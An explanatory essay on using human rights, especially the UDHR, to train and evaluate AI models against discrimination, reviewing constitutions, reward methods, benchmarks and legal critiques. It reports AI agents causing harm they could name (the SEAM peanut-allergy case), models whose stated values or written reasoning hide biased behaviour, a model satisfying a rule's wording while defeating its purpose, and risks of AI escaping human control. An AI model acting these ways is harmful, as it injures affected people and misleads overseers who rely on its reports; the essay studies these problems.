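Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. Under the new constitution, Claude should refuse to help a business act illegally against Claude's users, for example by discriminating illegally based on protected characteristics. When an employer gives Claude a résumé, the job applicant is not a user, so that rule does not clearly cover the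 hiring cases described earlier. More general passages on fairness and harm would have to cover them.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), described human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission, and an earlier version had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Equality is not one of the five, though a discriminatory decision could count as a harm.

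The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains why the company does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own. It says that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

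A lender might ask a model to apply the twelve-month rule from the lending example and refuse everyone with a break in employment. A model that puts the lender's intent first will probably comply, since the request mentions no protected characteristic. A model trained to look for indirect discrimination might ask whether the rule is necessary. The lender might welcome that question once but not with every application.

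### Judging an agent's mistakes by human rights

AI agents search databases, fill in forms and carry out other tasks, so their mistakes can harm people who never used them. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) tests whether the UDHR could provide training signals for agents. The three researchers, who all work at Google, asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to assess 100 simulated agent failures and say what the agent should have done in each case.

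The judges used two taxonomies, or lists of possible harms. One combines the UDHR with core principles of human rights law. The other, AIR 2024, sorts the safety rules of 8 government policies and 16 company policies into 314 detailed categories.

In one case, a user asked an agent whether a newly designed self-locking surgical suture was original enough to patent. The agent missed an earlier description of such a suture in a Japanese manual and wrongly concluded that the user could patent it. The judges noticed the mistake under both taxonomies, but gave different advice.

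| | AIR 2024 | Human rights taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Advice in a heavily regulated industry | A possible obstacle to affordable medical technology, which affects the right to health |
| What the agent should do | Call its findings preliminary, add disclaimers and recommend a patent attorney | Suggest clinical, toxicological and legal experts, and ways to license the suture cheaply in poor countries |

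Vazquez Llorente and colleagues argue that the company and government rules teach an agent to avoid liability, while the human rights taxonomy directs its attention to the people its work affects. The suture case supports this, but it also shows a drawback. The user had asked for a patent search, and an inventor might reasonably find advice on licensing in poor countries as unhelpful as a disclaimer. Neither set of advice addresses the agent's actual failure, which was missing the manual. Article 27 of the UDHR also protects the material interests of people who produce scientific work, so the Declaration supports both sides of this case.

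Whether the difference would matter in training depends on the method. If a judge only gives scores, and marks the agent's answer down equally under both taxonomies, the explanation doesn't affect the reward. The explanations would matter more in the first stage of Constitutional AI, where the model rewrites its answer in response to criticism. One taxonomy would produce examples with disclaimers, and the other examples with advice about access to medicine.

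The researchers also built two criteria from human rights practice into the judges' instructions. The vulnerability criterion calls for more caution when a mistake could harm people who are already disadvantaged. The irremediability criterion treats harm that nobody can undo, such as a death, as more serious than harm that can be reversed, such as a wrong bank charge. By these criteria, the Dutch tax authority's demands would count as much more serious for families who went on to lose custody of a child than for those who lost only money.

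The vulnerability criterion fits poorly with some methods of preventing discrimination. A judge can give extra weight to harm to disabled people or ethnic minorities only if it has information about who belongs to these groups, whereas Karvonen and Marks made hiring models fairer by preventing them from using information about race and sex. The Human Rights Committee's view of equality allows either approach, so the developer would have to choose one for each use.

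The experiment tested models as judges and did not train one. It shows that two models can apply a human rights taxonomy and that their feedback changes when they do, but not that an agent trained on the feedback would behave better or that a human rights lawyer would agree with it. Because the taxonomy and criteria went beyond the text of the UDHR, the experiment cannot separate the Declaration's effect from theirs. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that developers still need rules for cases where rights conflict, and that human rights lawyers and civil society should help write the constitutions.

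### Splitting a constitution into weighted criteria

A reward model gives an answer one number, which does not show how much discrimination counted against the answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into parts that a developer can inspect and change. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Their experiments used the 89 criteria that varied enough between answers to matter or that they wanted to adjust. A model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

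In an invented example with three criteria, each scored from 0 to 10, two answers compare as follows.

| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 8 | 6 |
| Discrimination | −0.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward | | 4.4 | 5.8 |

B wins here. If the developer set the weight on discrimination to zero, A would win by 6.4 to 5.8 because it is clearer. The two answers tie at a weight of −0.12, so a developer who wanted B to win would need a larger penalty than that.

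The researchers trained three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models first ranked sets of answers using the constitution as a guide, and the starting weights came from these rankings. The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each question and trained the model on those answers, which is simpler than reinforcement learning but serves the same purpose. Changing the weights on political argument moved the models' answers to the left or right, including on topics left out of the training. Rewarding helpfulness more made the models more helpful and also more harmful.

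Discrimination needed a special procedure because an unfavourable assessment of someone can be either prejudiced or deserved. The grader compares the original answer with new answers to the same request with the demographic information removed. If the substance changes, the original answer gets a worse score for discrimination. This is close to Žliobaitė's twin test, and it bases the reward partly on a comparison between people, which an ordinary judge reading one conversation does not make.

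The check has the same limits as the twin test. A twelve-month rule would pass because it produces the same answer with or without the applicant's ethnicity. As in the hiring audits, the grader may also misclassify ordinary instability as prejudice.

Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons with a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while the weighted criteria passed much less of it on to the trained model. Suppose judges tend to prefer stories with female nurses. An ordinary reward model reads the whole story and can learn that "she" raises the score. A model that receives only scores for accuracy, clarity and so on cannot directly reward the pronoun. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (also an author of the new study) relied on the same principle when they left past spending out of the hospital model.

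Some bias can still get through if it is linked to a criterion, for instance if the same judges write warmer comments about stories with female nurses and the list includes warmth. The method also relies on models to write the criteria and score the answers, and in these experiments the model being trained did the scoring. Outside the tests of helpfulness and harm, its rankings often agreed less well with those of established reward models. The criteria came from Anthropic's constitution, but the researchers say the procedure would work with other documents, which could include the UDHR. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each right.

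### UDHRBench and the limits of its labels

Researchers can test how a model reasons about rights, however it was trained. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the UDHR and put them to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. Half the questions called for a yes or no with a short explanation. The rest used scenarios, dilemmas and loaded assumptions to draw out reasoning that conflicts with rights. Two of the researchers then labelled the 4,496 answers.

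| | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the UDHR | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partly aligned | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Misaligned | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| No usable answer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, has the lowest share of misaligned answers only because a filter blocked many of its replies. Of the answers it gave, 11.7% were misaligned, slightly more than ChatGPT's 11.2%. Fanar comes from Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which employs most of the benchmark's creators.

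The models seldom rejected a right openly. Some answers about equality cited differences between human groups to justify unequal shares of resources or medical care. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all agreed that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. The researchers labelled these answers misaligned because none mentioned the feedback loop between patrols and arrests. A filter for slurs or hostile language would miss that omission.

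Some of the labels are open to dispute. Raad and colleagues also marked Grok and Gemini as misaligned for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible public death threats, reasoning that Article 9 forbids detention for predicted behaviour. Article 9 forbids "arbitrary" detention, and making such a threat is itself a crime in many countries. Human rights law also does not forbid every policy with unequal effects, since a state may have reasonable and objective grounds for sending more police where there is more violence. An answer that ignored the feedback loop was incomplete but did not necessarily endorse discrimination.

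The people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers. When they checked 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%, but colleagues who designed a test together may share the same reading of the law. The questions were also deliberately provocative, so the misalignment rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

The study's results on automated judges matter more for training. The researchers asked versions of the same four model families to label the answers as aligned or misaligned, leaving out the partly aligned ones. Given four examples, the OpenAI judge found 88% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the aligned ones. Given detailed instructions but no examples, Fanar found only 26% of the misaligned answers. Each model was also slightly worse at judging its own family's answers than those of other families, which is a drawback when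 a model supplies its own reward in training.

The judges disagreed most about borderline answers. When they had to classify 711 partly aligned answers as either aligned or misaligned, using the same instructions, the OpenAI judge labeled 62% misaligned, while Fanar labeled 91% aligned. A developer who trained on the OpenAI judge's choices would get a stricter model than one who trained on Fanar's, although both could truthfully say they had trained on the UDHR. Indirect discrimination cases are often borderline because they depend on whether a disadvantage is justified.

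High agreement with human labels can also make a model seem better at detecting violations than it is. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) used a language model to check answers against each article of the UDHR, and the model matched human labels in 91% of a sample of 150. Whether 91% is good depends on how many of those answers violated a right. If only 12 did, a model that never found a violation would be right 92% of the time.

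### Differences between languages and question formats

People hold rights under the UDHR whatever language they speak, but models respond differently to the same facts in different languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right for some other purpose, such as public safety. They covered Articles 4 to 27 and included mild and severe restrictions in normal times, civil unrest and natural disasters. Machine translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152.

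The researchers asked eleven models what they thought of each restriction. Scores ran from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement), with 3 as neutral. Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, from an average of 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5. A reward model trained only on English comparisons might leave such differences in place, and testing only in English would not detect them.

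The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and fair pay, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during unrest. Instructing a model to act as a defender of individual rights or of government authority changed its scores considerably. This matters because companies that build products on a language model routinely give it a role.

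The question format also affected the results. Models either chose a number or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then rated on the same scale. Four people also rated 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from the human ratings when picking numbers, but nine of the eleven did when writing paragraphs, and most of those nine accepted more restrictions than people did. A benchmark that uses only numerical answers could therefore make a model look closer to human judgement than its normal answers are.

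Part of the difference could come from how the answers were rated. Two human annotators who scored 100 of the written answers gave the same score only 56% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The non-English paragraphs were also machine-translated before GPT-4.1 rated them. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating the scenarios back into English, and they advise extra caution about Zulu.

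A high score can be justified, because Article 29 of the UDHR allows limits on rights where the law sets them to protect other people's rights or meet the just requirements of public order and the general welfare. A model that rejected every restriction would score 1 throughout, but it would wrongly reject an evacuation order before a flood. The large differences between languages are easier to criticise, since the facts and the law are the same in each.

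### Testing legal reasoning

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* introduces HumRightsBench, which tests models' knowledge of human rights law instead of their opinions. Its pilot covers the right to water and uses realistic scenarios checked by lawyers and other practitioners. For each scenario, the models had to identify the issue, recall the relevant rule, apply it to the facts and propose a remedy.

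The benchmark uses the distinction between duties to respect, protect and fulfil a right. A state fails to respect the right to water if it cuts off a village's supply without good reason. It fails to protect the right if it lets a factory poison the well, and fails to fulfil it if it never takes reasonable steps to provide a supply. A model that confuses these duties may blame the wrong party or suggest the wrong remedy.

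GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 all had difficulty with this test, with overall scores from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1 and scores on individual tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. On questions with fixed answers, they did worst at identifying which obligation someone had violated. Their answers also varied considerably when the researchers repeated the test.

Human experts' average ratings of the questions' accuracy ranged from 0.633 to 0.913, so some low model scores may reflect faults in the test. One right is also a narrow basis for conclusions about human rights law. Even so, weak detection of violations is a problem for training that relies on a model to judge other models by legal standards, because the judge cannot penalise violations it does not recognise.

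### Whether stated respect for rights predicts equal treatment

None of these three benchmarks measures whether a model treats people equally. UDHRBench comes closest, with 129 questions on Article 1 alone, but its questions test a model's judgments about unequal treatment. The scenarios by Samway and colleagues always describe the people affected as "people", so they cannot show whether a model would accept a restriction more readily for one ethnic group than another. HumRightsBench classifies discrimination as direct, indirect or intersectional (on several grounds at once), but its pilot applies those categories only to water.

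*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), by Javed and colleagues, tests whether models clearly affirm a right or hedge when asked about different demographic groups. Samway and colleagues report that the models hedged at different rates for different groups. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether one group has a right to education, and "it depends" for another, treats the two unequally in what it says. The test does not show how the same model would treat their job applications.

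The available evidence suggests that a model's statements are a poor guide to its decisions. Samway and colleagues cite research in which models' professed values only weakly matched their behaviour when those values were at stake. Similarly, in hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias.

Agents show a similar gap in safety. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for a user, on tasks where the danger becomes clear only by connecting information from different pages, such as ordering a meal with peanuts for a colleague whose allergy appears on another page. Several models could name the risk when asked but still caused the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Others noticed the problem and stopped. Two human reviewers examined a sample of the tasks and never said that a careful assistant should complete the harmful versions as asked.

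A likely reason for the gap is that a question about rights indicates which principle to apply, while a request to screen a résumé leaves the model to identify the relevant principle itself. A rights question can also make it obvious that someone is testing the model, as the identical applications in one hiring audit did. Rewarding good answers to rights questions teaches the model to answer them well, but may do little to improve how it screens résumés.

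To test whether the UDHR reduces bias, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in that one's constitution includes principles from the Declaration, then send both copies the same job applications under different names. If the gap between groups shrank only in the copy with the UDHR principles, the improvement could be attributed to them. The test should use several languages and realistic job descriptions, because earlier results varied with both. It should also compare outcomes for real disabled and non-disabled applicants, because changing names cannot reveal indirect discrimination of the kind alleged against Workday.

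## The argument for rights-based training and the objections to it

Until someone runs that test, the case for rights-based training rests mainly on an argument with five premises:

1. Biased automated systems already do serious harm.
2. Much of the harm comes from what developers train these systems to achieve.
3. Human rights are the best available standard for changing that.
4. Developers can build human rights norms into training well enough to help.
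5. The matter is urgent.

Without the fifth premise, developers would still have a reason to use rights-based training, but they could wait for better methods. A weakness in any of the other four premises would support a different remedy, such as better data, another standard or no automated system at all.

### Biased systems and biased people

People made most of these decisions before software did, and they treated groups unequally too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers. If a model is less biased than the people it replaces, using it can reduce harm even though some bias remains.

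The best-known evidence for this comes from bail decisions. In a 2017 study summarised in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and others estimated that following a model's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that a simple decision tree with a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' decisions, so human judgement may be less tailored to the individual than its defenders assume.

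The bail figures are hard to verify because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 20 of them because of something not in the files, such as a threat made in court, and releases the other 80, of whom 8 commit a crime. A model trained only on the files and outcomes will put everyone's risk at 10%, so it will predict 10 crimes if all 100 are released. If 8 of the jailed 20 would also have committed a crime, the actual number would be 16.

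In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges and risk scores and find that comparisons between the two give mixed results. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. Given one person who got into trouble and one who did not, the tools ranked the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions.

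*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which showing a judge a pretrial risk score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions less accurate, though newer language models might do better.

Child protection provides better evidence that software can help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in an American county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

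Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the group without it, although the teams investigated about the same number of families in both groups. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. The gaps in harm between groups also halved, but that result was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

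The workers did not always follow the score. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone, for legal and practical reasons, but they estimate that it would have done worse than workers who had access to it and would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Comparing only biased people with biased models therefore leaves out people assisted by models, who may do better than either would alone.

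A biased model is still worth improving even if it outperforms people, and it may be easy to improve, as Impact Pro was. Comparing a model with people helps decide whether to use it, and the comparison matters more when an improvement takes time. Some American states have held back child protection tools because of concerns about bias. If those tools would have worked as well as the one in the trial, some children suffered injuries during the delay that the tools could have prevented.

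### Objectives, data and institutions

In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Balayn and Gürses dispute that the main problem lies in training. They argue that European policymakers have treated discrimination by AI as a technical fault for companies to repair. In their view, this lets companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it, and draws attention away from whether an institution should use the system at all. Some tasks, such as inferring someone's character from their face, are unacceptable in any form.

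In the report's foreword, Sarah Chander of EDRi says that most harms to marginalised groups come from the way AI operates within wider structural discrimination. Several of the cases above support this. A fairer objective would not have changed the Dutch rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit, or stopped Detroit police from building a line-up around a face match.

Even a score that is distributed similarly across racial groups may not reduce disparities in an institution's decisions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allocated housing support using a common questionnaire that researchers had criticised as racially biased, then replaced it with a predictive model. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found that the new scores had a similar distribution across racial groups and that decisions followed them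 more closely than they had followed the old ones, but found no evidence of a matching fall in racial disparities in who received services.

In the child protection trial too, the design of the workers' task seems to have mattered more than the model's objective. The model had learned from records that were probably biased, and nobody had added a fairness term, but the workers who used it investigated Black children more fairly.

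Some harms, however, do come from the objective. Replacing Impact Pro's cost label removed most of the bias that researchers had measured, and no reform of hospital procedures could have done that as easily. Changing the objective can also complement institutional reform. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* states that designing AI to follow the law is no substitute for regulation and does not excuse a developer whose system causes harm.

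The concern about company power is harder to answer. A public standard such as the UDHR limits what a company can call fair, but the company still chooses how to interpret it. Outsiders could check that interpretation if companies had to publish their training principles and submit to independent tests, both of which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes. Nobody has measured how much of the total harm comes from training objectives. The cases support the claim that some of it does, but not the stronger claim that much of it does.

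### Why human rights

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, argue that every attempt to make AI fair relies on somebody's values, usually without saying so. Most fairness research comes from Western institutions and uses American legal categories. It therefore pays much more attention to race and sex than to language or religion, which Article 2 of the UDHR also lists. The researchers give three reasons for using human rights instead:

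- Human rights have support in many cultures, including African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.
- They come with an account of who owes what, covering companies and individuals as well as states.
- Campaigners and the people AI affects already use the language of rights, so it gives them a way to work with engineers.

Researchers checked 138 papers and abstracts from the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020 and found that only one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship. By contrast, three of the five sets of AI principles from civil society groups in another survey explicitly adopted a human rights framework.

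Prabhakaran and colleagues then answer four objections. One is that human rights are incomplete because they cover little of what matters about collective goods or the distribution of wealth. A country could respect everyone's right to equal treatment by lenders while a few families owned most of its land. The researchers largely accept this objection. They see human rights as a minimum that covers the most important claims, so respecting them is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

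Cultural relativists object that what one society considers a violation may be lawful and proper in another. The reply draws on the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that human rights are universal in a limited sense. They protect basic values that most cultures share against threats that modern states and markets create everywhere. Each society can add its own norms to these rights.

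This reply works better for the text of the UDHR than for a model trained on it. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) quotes the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who points out that charters use abstract language to promote agreement and leave disputes about substance for later. Developers face those disputes during training, because they must label particular answers as acceptable or not. Two countries that voted for Article 2 could disagree about many of the labels.

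Another objection is that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights strategically. They reply that anti-colonial movements used them too, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that protect these rights. The committee that drafted the UDHR, for example, included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India. This is a good answer about where the norms came from, but the companies that would now interpret them for AI are concentrated in a few countries, and people elsewhere may accept the UDHR and still object to how those companies interpret it.

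The remaining objection is that human rights leave out animals and other non-human life. The researchers reply that valuing human rights doesn't mean valuing nothing else, and that AI research needs to pay more attention to people who get hurt. They cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, few of which explained why the bias was harmful or to whom. Bajgar and Horenovsky would allow animals' rights to be added later, once enough countries agree on them.

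These replies show that human rights are a reasonable standard, but calling them the "best available" requires comparing them with the alternatives. Raters' preferences are easier to collect, but a majority may prefer something discriminatory. National equality law is more detailed and has courts to interpret it, but it differs between countries and can be unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests human rights as one response to unjust laws, but warns that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. Developers could use national law for the detail and human rights as a minimum standard. They would need to combine the two anyway, because the UDHR alone does not specify how large a difference in approval rates a lender may justify.

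### When rights conflict

A filter that removes racist posts protects some people from discrimination and limits other people's freedom of expression. If it also removes harmless posts more often when they are in a minority dialect, as some filters have, it limits that minority's expression and discriminates against them. Prabhakaran and colleagues say researchers need to work out who holds which rights in such a case and how protecting one person could put another at risk.

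Courts already have methods for resolving conflicts between rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that most human rights are principles that judges weigh against each other according to the facts of the case, so nobody can say in advance whether privacy or free speech should prevail. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, and judges may not weigh them against anything.

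In the loan model, an absolute right resembles a constraint, which no gain in accuracy can override. A right that judges weigh resembles a penalty with the weight λ, except that λ would have to change from case to case. The ban on direct discrimination is close to absolute, since European law allows few justifications for breaking it, while the ban on indirect discrimination is one that judges weigh.

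A fixed λ would therefore get some cases wrong. A high penalty for offensive content might suit a school's chatbot but stop a historian from quoting Nazi propaganda. Bajgar and Horenovsky think AI could learn from court decisions to imitate the balancing. That is plausible for conflicts with many precedents, but less so for new ones, where judges disagree.

### Whether equality law can be automated

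European discrimination law may depend too much on context to write into software. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) examined how European courts decide discrimination cases. A court must settle which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is, which evidence counts and whether the challenged rule is sufficiently justified. The legislation deliberately leaves these questions open, and judges often answer them from common sense, without statistics. The researchers call this approach "contextual equality".

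The choice of comparison alone can change the result. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women see a job advert, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women apply. Of the applicants, 100 men and 60 women are qualified, and the employer hires 20 men and 12 women.

| People compared | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the advert | 2% | 1.2% |
| Everyone who applied | 10% | 12% |
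| Qualified applicants | 20% | 20% |

Women do worse on the measure in the first row, better on the second and equally well on the third. A developer who adds a fairness constraint has to choose one of these measures before any court has considered the case. Wachter and colleagues object that this transfers a political decision from judges to developers, who can pick whichever measure makes their system look best. Because the measures conflict, a developer cannot avoid the choice by satisfying all of them.

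They recommend a more modest use of statistics, called conditional demographic disparity, which compares outcomes for different groups among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose one university department accepts 20% of applicants and another accepts 60%, and each accepts men and women at the same rate. If 80 of 100 women apply to the stricter department and 80 of 100 men apply to the other, the two departments together accept 28% of women and 52% of men. Comparing applicants within each department makes the disparity disappear.

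A court would still have to decide whether the disparity should disappear. The university might have given fewer places to the subjects that women tend to choose, and comparing within departments would hide that. Wachter and colleagues therefore offer their measure as evidence for judges and set no threshold at which a disparity becomes illegal.

One reply is that developers can train a system to reduce a large disparity without a legal ruling on whether it is discriminatory. Reducing the disparity lowers the risk of discrimination, and a court can still find the result unlawful. This reply seems right when the disparity is large and has no obvious justification. It is weaker when equality on one measure creates inequality on another, as happened with Smart Check.

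Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, go further and express much of British equality law, which is close to EU law, in mathematical terms. They criticise the usual fairness measures for treating every difference in predictions as suspect. The law often accepts genuine differences between people, so they focus on differences in a model's errors. If 80% of one group and 70% of another would repay a loan, a model that predicts those rates is accurate for both groups, but one that predicts 80% and 60% underestimates the second group.

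Equality law sometimes forbids decisions based on a real difference between groups. The EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices, although sex helps predict risk. Sargeant and Magnusson add that removing the protected characteristic does not avoid direct discrimination if the model uses an exact proxy, such as pregnancy for sex. They also warn that a model designed to comply with American law may break British law.

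Their measure depends on how many people would really repay, which nobody can observe. A developer has only records, and the arrest data behind COMPAS show how far records may differ from the truth. The formal version makes a developer's assumptions easier to see and challenge, but a court would still have to decide whether to accept them. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that fairness measures and court rulings both depend on moral assumptions that often go unstated.

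Legal alignment, the 2026 proposal to design AI to follow legal rules and methods, depends less on formulas. Developers could translate rules into code, as earlier attempts to automate the law did, but language models can work with statutes and judgments as written. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, they could also use lawyers' methods for handling unclear rules, including precedent, principles of interpretation and the weighing of competing interests.

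*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model in this position to a judge, who starts with the rule, looks at how earlier courts applied it and turns to broader values when the precedents allow more than one answer. A developer could similarly give a model a ban on indirect discrimination together with decided cases, such as the ruling on the Breeze dating app. If asked to screen tenants by length of employment, the model could compare the request with those cases instead of applying a fixed threshold.

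This answers the complaint that software is too rigid, but three problems remain. Current models are still unreliable at identifying violations, as results on the rights benchmarks show. A model that reads one request at a time cannot detect a disparity that appears only across thousands of them. And a developer must choose whose law applies when, for example, a company in California runs a hiring agent for a Dutch employer and rejects an applicant in London.

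A model may also learn to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A hiring model that developers penalise for mentioning disability might instead reject disabled applicants for gaps in employment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* recommends testing for such loopholes and describes legal compliance as a lower bound on good behaviour. So far, the strongest evidence that developers can encode equality well enough to help comes from models that make one kind of decision with measurable results, such as approving loans.

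### Scale, feedback and AI agents

A small bias can hurt many people when one model makes decisions for many organizations. If a model wrongly refuses one extra person in every 1,000, an office that handles 500 applications may never notice, but ten million decisions will produce 10,000 extra wrongful refusals. Wachter and colleagues point out that the victims may not notice either. Someone who faces a hostile interviewer has a reason to suspect discrimination, while an applicant whose résumé a program filters out may never learn why.

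Scale is a less clear reason for haste than it first appears. It also makes repairs efficient, since one change to a shared model reaches everyone at once, while retraining thousands of interviewers could take years. And Wachter and colleagues note that with millions of records, statistical tests can detect differences too small to matter to anyone.

Feedback is a stronger reason to act quickly in some systems than in others. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, police make arrests in proportion to their patrols, and one neighbourhood starts with 60% of the patrols. If the police assign next year's patrols in proportion to this year's arrests, the split stays at 60:40 indefinitely. If they send 80% of patrols to whichever neighbourhood had more arrests, the split becomes 80:20 after one year and stays there. Under either policy, the bias persists but doesn't grow every year, so each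 year of delay adds another year of unequal policing.

AI agents strengthen the case for acting early. A regulator can test a loan model by examining its approvals, but an agent that finds tenants might search for candidates, answer their questions and arrange viewings. It could treat people unequally at any of these steps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that lawmakers designed existing rules for people and organisations, not for billions of small actions by software. Courts that deal with violations one at a time could not keep up, so building compliance into the agents might work better.

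But urgency is not a reason to prefer training to other remedies. Suspending a system or adding an independent audit can be quicker, and some critics think certain systems should not be used at all. Balayn and Gürses warn that hastily written rules on debiasing can have harmful side effects. For example, a company that must show quick progress on bias might collect more sensitive data about minorities or choose whichever fairness measure is easiest to meet.

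### Present harms and future risks

Some researchers think society should worry less about biased software than about future AI that could escape human control and kill or disempower vast numbers of people. They argue that such a catastrophe would be far worse than today's discrimination and perhaps irreversible. Others reply that discrimination is already hurting identifiable people, and that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from them.

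*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether concern about catastrophe diverts research funding or parliamentary time from immediate harms.

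Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a standard that could serve both concerns. They focus on negative rights, which protect people from harm and interference, such as the rights to life and property. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as education, and the researchers see no reason to require every AI system to provide it. They also think governments would agree more easily on negative rights than on a full set of human values.

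Their proposal separates a system's goal from the limits on how it may pursue that goal. Before acting, the system would estimate the chance that a court-like body would find that its plan violates someone's rights. It could learn to do this partly from past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The system would reject any plan above a set level of risk and subtract a penalty from the reward for each remaining plan.

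The penalty has to be large enough that no success at the task can make up for it:

penalty = highest possible reward / highest acceptable risk

If the best possible result is worth 100 points and the acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with a 1 in 100 risk then has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, so doing nothing scores better. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 risk has an expected penalty of only 10 points, so the system will choose it if the plan gains more than 10 points. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the denominator as the probability of respecting the right, but the formula gives the protection they want only if the denominator is the acceptable risk of a violation. The formula also requires a limit on the reward, since otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

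*Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), a shorter version of the proposal by the same two researchers on Verfassungsblog, would make producers of autonomous AI legally responsible for preventing violations. Specific laws would still handle most cases, and this general duty would cover harms that no legislator had foreseen.

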